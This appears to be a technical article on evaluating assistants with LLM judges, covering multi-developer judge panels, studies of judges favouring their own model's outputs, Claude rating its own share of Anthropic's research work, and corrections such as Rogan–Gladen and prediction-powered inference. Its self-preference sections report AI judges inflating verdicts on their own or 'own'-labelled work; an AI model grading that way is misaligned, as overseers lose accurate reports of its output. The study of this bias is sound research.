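### What panels from different developers have achieved

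Early results for panels of judges were encouraging. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) gave three judges a reference answer for each question, and the panel's agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.79, higher than the judges achieved alone. Models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it correctly, because the reference supplied the information they lacked. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites another study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings more closely than one large judge did. When a correct reference prevents the factual errors that judges share, more of the remaining errors are probably isolated slips, which voting can remove.

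The gains are smaller on harder material. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of judges from different companies, and the panel was never significantly more accurate than its best member, even with larger models or more reasoning. But a team without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel can still protect it from choosing a poor one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues found that a panel did better overall than paid online workers at picking out the few bad texts among many good ones, though the task was difficult for both.

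Jain and colleagues found that LLM judges of programming feedback often missed the same mistakes, and Grayzel's results on olympiad proofs allow an estimate of how much judges' errors overlap. A majority of the three judges passed 107 of the 659 bad proofs, including 45 that all three passed. If the judges had erred independently and the majority had still passed 107, all three would have passed at most about 11. Some bad proofs were evidently hard for every model to fault, and they pass even under a rule that fails a proof when any judge objects.

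Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics without human labels made five judges agree more with each other but did not bring them closer to human ratings. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an extreme example from a Thai bar exam. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave one answer 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5 points, while three human examiners gave it 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0. The examiner who gave 1.0 considered a missing legal provision decisive. GPT-5.4 Pro noted the same omission but deducted much less for it. The judges' scores were close to the human average of 5.3, but someone who saw only those scores would not know that experts disputed the answer.

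*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, shows how a team can test a panel as a whole. Three judges from different developers grade each essay with the reference solution in the prompt, and the benchmark uses the median score. The researchers also submit three control answers for every case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. These controls are useful because the median can't correct leniency that all three judges share. The shop could do the same with planted failures taken from real mistakes, such as the 30-day reply to a customer with sale shoes. If all three judges pass that reply, adding the returns policy to the prompt would help more than adding a fourth judge.

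## Judges that grade their own model's outputs

If the shop builds its assistant on one language model, its engineers may well use the same model as the judge. The judge may then show self-preference, favouring its own output over an equally good one. The hard part of measuring this is establishing that the two outputs are equally good.

Suppose the shop's model, X, and a rival, Y, each answer 100 customer questions. Support agents compare the replies and prefer X's in 70 cases. Model X, acting as the judge, prefers its own reply in 75. That looks like vanity, but a perfect judge would have chosen X's reply 70 times. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as the share of votes a judge gives itself minus the share it deserves, and split it into two parts:

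$$\text{bias} = (1 - a)\,u - a\,(1 - m)$$

Here $a$ is the share of pairs in which the judge's own output is better, $u$ is how often it votes for its own output when that output is worse, and $m$ is how often it does so when that output is better. If X votes for its own output in 12 of the 30 pairs where that output is worse and 63 of the 70 where it is better, the bias is $0.30 \times 0.40 - 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points.

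Even the 12 undeserved votes don't prove self-preference. X may simply have been unable to tell which reply was better and guessed.

### Recognition and predictability

The first influential evidence came from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). In tests on news summaries, it reported a linear correlation between how well a model recognised its own summaries and how strongly it preferred them. A judge may favour its own work because it recognises it, but a model whose summaries were both distinctive and good would also score high on both measures.

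In the same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a different cause in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They argued that judges favour text with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

$P$ is the probability the model assigns to each of the text's $n$ tokens, given the tokens before it. A model's own writing is usually predictable to that model. On this account, the judge scores predictable text higher, whoever wrote it.

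Later work has weakened both findings but has not settled the cause. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models chose their own answers more often, largely because those answers were better. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference correlated with self-recognition and output length, and less strongly with perplexity.

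### Comparing with another model's wrong answers

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for guessing. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference model's answer, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with a third model's, which had also lost to the reference answer, and asked the judge again. Self-preference is the difference:

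$$\Delta = P(\text{vote for own bad answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's bad answer})$$

If X can't do the maths in a question, it may choose its own wrong answer half the time, but it should choose another model's wrong answer just as often, so $\Delta$ is zero.

The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and nine datasets. A few of their results show how much the outcome varies:

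| Judge and task | Votes for its own bad answer | Excess over another model's bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths (MATH-500) | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
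| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Their headline claim is that the judges' difficulty with the questions accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference measured earlier. This figure matches the average percentage fall across all the published results except the four on news summaries, so it doesn't mean that each judge's bias shrinks by nine tenths. The average counts Llama 3.2's drop from 18.7% to −12.6 points as a fall of 167%. Results below zero therefore offset those where a large bias remains. About half of the results (28 of 54) are still statistically significant.

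The effect reversed on news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points more likely to vote for a worse summary by another model than for a worse one of their own. This result depends on GPT-5's ratings, because the researchers used GPT-5 to determine which summaries were worse, with a prompt they had checked against a small set of human judgments. If the result holds, these two judges showed no self-preference that self-recognition could explain.

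The remaining self-preference is concentrated in larger models. On multiple-choice questions, the excess for Qwen 2.5 rose at every step from 3 billion parameters to 72 billion. The control also changed which judges looked worst. On coding problems, Qwen 2.5 72B had one of the lower rates of voting for its own bad answers (25.8%) but the largest excess (10.3 points). Asking judges to reason step by step before judging had no consistent effect, and it increased self-preference in some of the Qwen models.

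A third model's bad answer might be more obviously bad than the judge's own, which would make the judge look biased towards itself. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only third-model answers with the same wrong result as the judge's, and the findings were similar but had more sampling error. Most of the judges date from 2024, and other LLMs decided which answer was better on the open-ended tasks.

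A judge that picks its own wrong answer because it can't do the maths still inflates its own score, and the team has to correct for that. The control identifies the cause, which helps the team decide whether to try another company's model.

### Hiding the author, then naming one

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove writing style, they had each model choose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier could still name the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. All ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without knowing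 which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also placed its selections among the best. At the other end, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own selections 0.90 points below the rest. The researchers then fitted a model that allows for the quality of each selector's work and the severity of each judge:

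$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \times \text{own} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{selection}$$

The self-preference term $\beta_S$ was +0.18 points with all ten judges, but only +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Those two put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every quality. A judge that gives everything much the same score can seem to favour itself in this statistical model if other judges rate its selections poorly, which is probably what happened.

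"Self-preference disappears" is therefore true of the average judge. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was again not significant, but its standard deviation across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality rated. Some judges may still favour their own selections and others may mark them down, so the average is of little use to a team that relies on a single judge.

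In the second experiment, each judge rated pairs of selections, one its own and one from another model, that it had scored almost equally when blind. The prompt labelled each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, and the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with its blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points under "own" and changed little under "other", while GPT-5.5 took off 0.34 points under "other" and changed little under "own". Six judges both raised scores under "own" and lowered them under "other".

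These two results don't apply equally well to ordinary grading. The first experiment deliberately removed the phrasing and layout that might let a judge recognise its own work, but a support reply is prose and has both. The experiment therefore can't show that judges are impartial when they grade prose blind. It does count against recognition of, or familiarity with, a model's *choices* as a cause of bias, though picking a sentence from a list is not the same as finding its wording predictable. The task also has no right answers, and nobody checked the four ratings against human ones.

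The label effect has better support. Chae and colleagues repeated that experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rewritten in a common style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall effect was about a third as large as with the story selections. Most product tests don't label outputs this way, but a review prompt containing the words "your previous answer" does, and so does a transcript containing the model's name.

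### Self-preference in pass-or-fail checks

All of the evidence so far comes from comparing outputs or rating them on a scale. Pombal and colleagues tested pass-or-fail verdicts, the kind the shop's judge gives. Their measure needs only false-pass rates:

$$R = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone has an $R$ of 1. The average leaves out models from the judge's own family.

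On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had an $R$ above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. The larger of those two ratios was 1.30, for Qwen 3 235B. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was whether a program passes a given test, the ratios were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an $R$ of 1.8, GPT-oss-120B had 6.0 and GPT-5 had 20.

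The ratio of 20 is partly due to a small denominator. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by such a small number can produce a very large ratio. To check whether GPT-5's rare coding mistakes were just harder to spot, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. However, this controls for what judges in general find hard, not for what GPT-5 in particular overlooks. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread it again when it grades the program, which would be a shared error rather than self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' check with matching wrong answers could separate the two explanations, but nobody has yet combined it with pass-or-fail grading of code.

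A program can't check answers against the human-written criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different model families as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general severity, they found that GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11. The two Llama judges passed their own failures less often than they passed other models' failures. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault.

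Clear criteria reduce self-preference but don't remove it. On IFEval, pass-or-fail grading showed much less self-preference than pairwise comparison. Grading one criterion per call showed slightly more than grading all of them together, though it has other advantages. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. When five models take turns judging, as in Zhu and colleagues' CyclicJudge, each still grades a fifth of its own answers.

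### Models trained on the judge's outputs

*Preference Leakage* (2025), which Pombal and colleagues cite, found that judges can also favour the outputs of models trained on synthetic data the judges generated. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, so a model's name is a poor guide to whether it is independent of the judge. If the shop had trained a small open model on 5,000 replies written by GPT-5, a GPT-5 judge would be grading a close imitation of itself. The engineers should therefore ask what the assistant was trained on as well as who sells it. If the developer doesn't disclose this, the only safeguard is to measure the judge's errors on the assistant's own outputs.

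### Same model or different family

Husain and Shankar say it is usually fine to use the same model for the product and the judge if the judge makes narrow pass-or-fail decisions. They tell teams to aim for a high true positive rate and true negative rate on held-out labels instead of avoiding a model family. They don't recommend using the same model to judge open-ended quality, and they advise against building such judges at all.

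The stricter policy is to always take the judge from another model family, as Contreras did in the study of self-reports. The results on LiveCodeBench are the best argument for it, because judges passed their own failures more often even though a program could check the criterion.

The right policy depends on how the team will use the score. If the shop only wants to know how good its current assistant is, Husain and Shankar's advice holds. The engineers measured the TNR of 40% on this assistant's own replies, so that figure already reflects any self-preference. A judge from another family with a TNR of 30% and the same TPR would be a worse judge.

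A comparison between two assistants is fair only if the judge is equally lenient toward both. Suppose the shop is considering a rival model whose replies are also 70% good. The judge passes 95% of good replies from either assistant, but it passes 60% of its own model's bad replies and 40% of the rival's. The shop's assistant gets a pass rate of 84.5% and the rival gets $0.665 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 78.5\%$, a 6-point gap between equally good assistants. The shop can't detect this difference in leniency by measuring the TNR on its own assistant alone.

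### A test for one judge

The engineers can find out whether their judge has this problem as follows:

1. Remove model names and phrases such as "your answer" from the judge's prompt.
2. Have both assistants answer the same customer questions, and have support agents label the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them.
3. Run the judge on the bad replies from each and calculate the two false-pass rates.
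4. Run a second judge, unrelated to either assistant, on the same replies.
5. Where possible, repeat the comparison on replies with the same mistake, such as a 30-day limit for sale items.

Step 4 is needed because one assistant's mistakes may be harder to spot than the other's. If the shop's judge passes 60% of its own model's bad replies and 40% of the rival's, and the unrelated judge passes 50% and 45%, then 5 points of the 20-point gap probably come from the replies themselves. The remaining 15 points are the estimate of self-preference. The good replies need the same comparison, because a judge could also favour its own model by rejecting fewer of them.

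The samples have to be large. With 60 bad replies from each assistant, the 20-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. The 15-point estimate has a range of about −10 to 40 if the two judges' errors are unrelated, and a narrower range if they overlap. It would take about 200 bad replies from each assistant to distinguish 15 points from zero. A gap of 6 points, which is closer to the typical result on IFEval, would take more than 500 from each even to detect in step 3. At the shop's failure rate, though, a gap that size would change the comparison by less than 2 points.

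A team that can't collect so many labels should use an unrelated judge for comparisons, as long as that judge is about as accurate. For a test of one product, the team can keep whichever judge makes fewer errors.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prominent case, its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index draws on internal work records, including Slack messages, and uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at level 3 or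 above.

Claude also helped produce the ratings. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July Anthropic sampled 20% of its activity each week and that an agent built on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

The index measures who did the work, not how good it is, so this isn't self-preference in the strict sense. The label experiment is the closest evidence, because work records normally show who did what, so the rater can't be blind. But that experiment measured praise, and nobody has shown that a model also gives itself too much credit for joint work.

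If the rater had the same error rates in both months, leniency can't explain the rise to 26%. It put fewer than 1% of all tasks at level 4 in February, so it can have wrongly promoted only about 1% of lower-level tasks to level 4 in either month. Its error rate may have grown, however, if more tasks now fall near the border between levels 3 and 4. If it wrongly promoted one in ten level-3 tasks in August, the true level-4 share would be about 19%. The rise would still be very large, despite the sizeable error.

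TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic compared the July tasks with those of January and found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people. This comparison tests whether the mix of work had changed, not whether the ratings are right. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor metrics such as this index, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

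An outside assessment published in November concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based this conclusion on internal data and staff interviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work, because development could double in speed whether Claude led 10% or 40%. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To test Claude's ratings directly, the embedded evaluators could have people who know the work rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often the two disagree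 at the border between levels 3 and 4.

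## Correcting a reported pass rate for the judge's errors

Once a team has measured its judge's TPR and TNR, it can work backwards from the reported pass rate to the true one. Solved for the true rate $p$, the pass-rate equation becomes

$$p = \frac{\text{reported} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

For the shop's 200 replies, the formula gives $(0.845 + 0.40 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.40 - 1) = 0.245/0.35 = 0.70$. This result had to be correct because the TPR and TNR come from the same 200 replies. The formula becomes useful when the judge grades replies that nobody has labelled.

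Epidemiologists developed this correction for medical tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gives a formula to correct it. Suppose 1% of a population has a disease, and a test gives the right result for 95% of sick people and 95% of healthy people. About 5.9% of the population will test positive, most of them healthy, and the formula turns the 5.9% back into 1%. This formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

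### Youden's J

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J, after the statistician William Youden, who published it in 1950 as a rating for diagnostic tests. The difference between two systems' reported pass rates equals the true difference multiplied by J, which is 0.35 for the shop's judge.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that teams should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which equals $(J + 1)/2$ and ranks judges in the same order. In one example, two judges checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, 83 of which had them. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had the higher overall accuracy (90% against 85%) because most of the responses were harmless. But A had a J of 0.61 and B only 0.49, so A would preserve more of a difference between two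 models.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy. The simulated judges had error rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%, so these percentages don't show how much the choice of measure matters among real judges.

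A judge with a J of zero passes good and bad replies equally often. If it passes 90% of each, it reports 90% for every assistant, and the formula divides zero by zero. The formula gives an answer when J is small but not zero, though dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of one point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by 2.9 points with the shop's J of 0.35, and would move it by 20 points with a J of 0.05.

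The formula can also give impossible results. The shop's judge should report a pass rate between about 60% (if every reply is bad) and 95% (if every reply is good). If it reported 97%, the corrected rate would be 106%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, warns that such a result is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. A small excess may be chance, but a large one means the judge's error rates have changed or were measured badly. Capping the corrected rate at 100% would hide the problem.

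### A new version with 1,000 replies

The shop's engineers release a new version of the assistant and run the judge on 1,000 of its replies. The judge passes 88%. Using the old TPR and TNR, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.88 + 0.40 - 1}{0.35} = \frac{0.28}{0.35} = 0.80$$

This looks like a gain of 10 points over the old version's 70%. To find out how firm it is, the engineers need the variance of the corrected rate, which Lee and colleagues give as

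$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{J^2}$$

Here $r$ is the reported rate on $n$ new replies. The TNR is estimated from $m_0$ labelled bad replies and the TPR from $m_1$ labelled good ones. Each term in the numerator accounts for one source of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Measured on | Share of the variance |
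|---|---|---|
| The reported rate | 1,000 new replies | 22% |
| The TNR | 60 labelled bad replies | 33% |
| The TPR | 140 labelled good replies | 45% |

The variance is 0.0039, so the 95% interval is 80% ± 12 points, or 68 to 92%. Lee and colleagues add a small-sample adjustment that shifts this to about 68 to 93%. The interval for the uncorrected figure would be 88% ± 2 points, which looks much more precise but measures only how often this judge passes replies. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals around the uncorrected rate hardly ever contained the true rate, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time.

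The old version's 70% comes from 200 replies, so it also has a margin of about 6 points. The gain is therefore 10 ± 14 points, so the engineers haven't established that the new version is better.

Grading more replies would help very little. Even with unlimited new replies, the margin would only fall from 12 to 11 points, whereas doubling the human labels would reduce it to just under 10. The TPR contributes most of the uncertainty, although the engineers measured it on more replies than the TNR. Most of the new replies are good, so an error of one point in the TPR moves the corrected rate by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the TNR. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between good and bad outputs:

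$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{TNR}}{1-\text{TPR}}}\; m_1$$

For 200 labels, the rule gives 64 bad replies and 136 good ones, which is almost what the shop has. The rule assumes both rates are close to 100%, so it is only a rough guide for this judge.

Showing that a version has improved is easier than measuring by how much. Suppose the engineers had also run the judge on 1,000 replies from the old version and got 84.5% again. The reported rates would differ by 3.5 ± 3 points. If the judge has the same TPR and TNR for both versions, correcting the rates widens this gap but can't reverse it, so the engineers could conclude that the new version is better without knowing the TPR or TNR exactly.

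For some assistants, the uncorrected rate is closer to the truth. If 90% of the new replies were good, the judge would report about 91.5%, an error of 1.5 points, while the corrected rate would have a margin of 11 points. According to Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, epidemiologists have known about this since at least 2003. But the engineers can't tell whether the uncorrected rate is closer without an estimate of the true rate.

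Lee and colleagues extend the correction to rating scales by replacing the TPR and TNR with a table of how often the judge gives each rating to outputs of each true rating. They simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations and a judge that favoured the middle ones. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. The table for a six-point scale has 36 entries, so filling it takes many more labels than filling a pass-or-fail table.

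### When the judge's error rates change

The corrected 80% depends on the judge making errors at the same rates as before. Suppose the engineers fixed the mistakes that the judge could see, so that most of the remaining ones are errors it shares with the assistant. If its TNR falls to 20%, the same reported 88% means

$$\frac{0.88 + 0.20 - 1}{0.95 + 0.20 - 1} = \frac{0.08}{0.15} = 0.53$$

The new version would then be much worse than the old one, although its reported rate is higher. The interval of 68 to 92% does not account for this, because it reflects only sampling error in the old TNR. The error can also go in the other direction. With a TPR of 88% and the original TNR, a reported rate of 88% would mean that every reply was good.

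A support agent can tell the 80% and 53% cases apart in an hour or two by reading 50 random replies that the judge passed. If the old error rates still hold, about 14% of passed replies are bad, so the agent should find about 7. If the TNR has fallen to 20%, 42% are bad and the agent should find about 21. A random sample of 50 would rarely make one case look like the other. This check needs far fewer labels than measuring the TNR again, which takes dozens of bad replies.

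The engineers should run this check whenever they change the assistant's model, its instructions or the judge, and whenever customers start asking about something new. They need a fresh labelled sample if the number of bad replies is well above or below 7, or if the corrected rate is far outside 0 to 100%.

The judge's error rates may also depend on an observable feature, such as reply length. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the TPR and TNR separately for short and long replies, correcting each group and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a similar option in its method, constrained maximum likelihood, which estimates the true pass rate that best explains the data while keeping the judge's error rates within bounds. Grouping fixes the problem only if the engineers choose the right feature and have enough labels in each group.

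### Correcting a comparison between two systems

Correcting two systems' scores with the same error rates can distort the comparison more than leaving the scores uncorrected. In the earlier self-preference example, the shop's judge gave pass rates of 84.5% and 78.5% to two equally good assistants. If the engineers correct both with the TPR and TNR measured on their own assistant, they get 70% and 53%. This widens the false gap from 6 points to 17, because the correction divides the gap by J.

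Fiedler shows that every method that shares error rates in this way magnifies a mismatch by 1/J. In his simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points and the judge's J was 0.30 for the first model. The shared correction did worse as the judge's J for the second model moved further from that value. When the two J values differed by 0.30, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

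He then tested real judges on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by comparing two small open models. On maths questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B's, so using one correction for both models was defensible. On biology questions the figures were 0.18 and 0.53, and the shared correction made the more accurate model look worse, with an interval that appeared to rule out the true result. The biology gap isn't explained by the judge and Gemma 3 belonging to the same model family, since Mistral Large showed a similar gap as a judge (0.09 against 0.38).

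Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, the difference between the two values, and an interval for that difference. If the interval excludes zero, a team shouldn't use the same error rates for both systems. If it includes zero, sharing the rates may still be wrong, because small samples give wide intervals. The check also requires labels from both systems, which uses up much of the labeling effort that sharing would save.

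### Prediction-powered inference

If the engineers plan to label new replies anyway, they may not need the Rogan–Gladen formula. With human labels on 200 random replies from the new version, they could estimate its pass rate to within about 5.5 points, less than half the margin of error on the corrected 80%. The shop's 200 old labels are worth reusing only because the shop already has them.

Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's scores gives a better estimate of the pass rate than using the same number of labels directly, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited outputs. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be at least 85% for correction to be better at even one true pass rate, and about 89% if the true rate is 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was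 among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to combine new labels with the judge's verdicts. A team labels a small random sample of outputs, runs the judge on that sample and on a much larger unlabelled one, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} v_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (h_j - v_j)$$

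Here $v$ is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), $h$ is the human label, and $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled outputs. The first average is the ordinary reported pass rate. The second is the difference between the human and judge pass rates on the outputs that both graded.

Suppose a support agent labels 200 further replies from the new version and passes 164 of them (82%), while the judge passes 180 (90%). The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the engineers subtract 8 points from the 88% it reported on the 1,000 unlabelled replies and get 80%. The labels alone would have given 82%, but the judge passed a slightly higher share of the labelled replies than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to be a little better than average.

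The estimate is unbiased because the judge's average verdict enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over many repetitions the two cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \mathbb{E}[v] + \mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[v] = \mathbb{E}[h]$$

This argument requires the labelled replies to be a random sample from the same source as the unlabelled ones, but the judge can be inaccurate, and its errors can depend on a reply's length, its style or the model that wrote it.

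A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier than the labels alone. A tuning weight $\lambda$ prevents this by controlling how much the judge counts:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar v_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar v_{\text{labelled}})$$

The bars stand for averages. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the same estimate as before, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and with a well-chosen $\lambda$ it never does worse than the labels alone. For the shop, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.44, which gives $82 + 0.44 \times (88 - 90) = 81.1\%$.

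The table compares the margins of error, assuming the new version's true pass rate is 80% and the judge's TPR and TNR are still 95% and 40%.

| Method | Human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 200 from the old version | ± 12.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 200 from the new version | ± 13.0 points |
| Labels alone | 200 from the new version | ± 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 200 from the new version | ± 5.8 points |
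| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.44$ | 200 from the new version | ± 5.1 points |

Rogan–Gladen does badly with new labels because it uses them only to measure the TPR and TNR, and ignores the direct evidence they give about the pass rate. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found the tuned method more precise, with the largest advantage for weak judges. In his own simulations, with separate labels for each model, the tuned method's coverage stayed close to the nominal 95% even when the judge's J was low.

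Rogan–Gladen is the better method when the labels come from an old version of the assistant. The judge was 14.5 points too generous on the old version's replies, so prediction-powered inference with those labels would give $88 - 14.5 = 73.5\%$. This subtracts too much, because a better assistant writes fewer bad replies for the judge to pass. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, where the labelled and unlabelled samples differed only in their share of good outputs, Rogan–Gladen remained accurate and prediction-powered inference didn't. The shop should therefore use Rogan–Gladen and check a few passed replies if its labels come from an earlier version. If it has random labels from the current version, it should use the tuned prediction-powered estimate.

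### At most twice the labels

The judge narrowed the margin in the table only slightly, making 200 labels as good as about 237 without it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove the ceiling mentioned earlier, which limits this benefit when the graded models are strong.

The limit applies when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model's outputs are good. In that case, an unbiased estimate from human labels on $n$ randomly chosen outputs, plus any number of judge verdicts, can be no more precise than one from $2n$ human labels alone. For a model with a true pass rate of 90%, the limit therefore applies if the judge is right between 50% and 90% of the time.

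The proof has two parts. With unlimited verdicts, the tuned prediction-powered estimate makes each label worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. A general result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can have, and here it equals the variance of the tuned estimate. No cleverer correction can therefore do better. The researchers then search through all the TPRs and TNRs that the condition allows and find that $\rho^2$ never exceeds one half.

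Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge also gives 900 correct verdicts. The judge's 100 mistakes do the least damage if it fails all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 right ones. The 800 answers it passes are then all right, but an answer it fails is as likely to be right as wrong. The average variance per answer falls from $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ to $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, so each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. This figure approaches 2 only as the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy.

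To measure a 90% pass rate to within 3 points, a team needs about 384 labels without a judge. With the best possible judge that is right 90% of the time, it still needs about 213. It also needs new labels for each new model, because the judge's bias may have changed.

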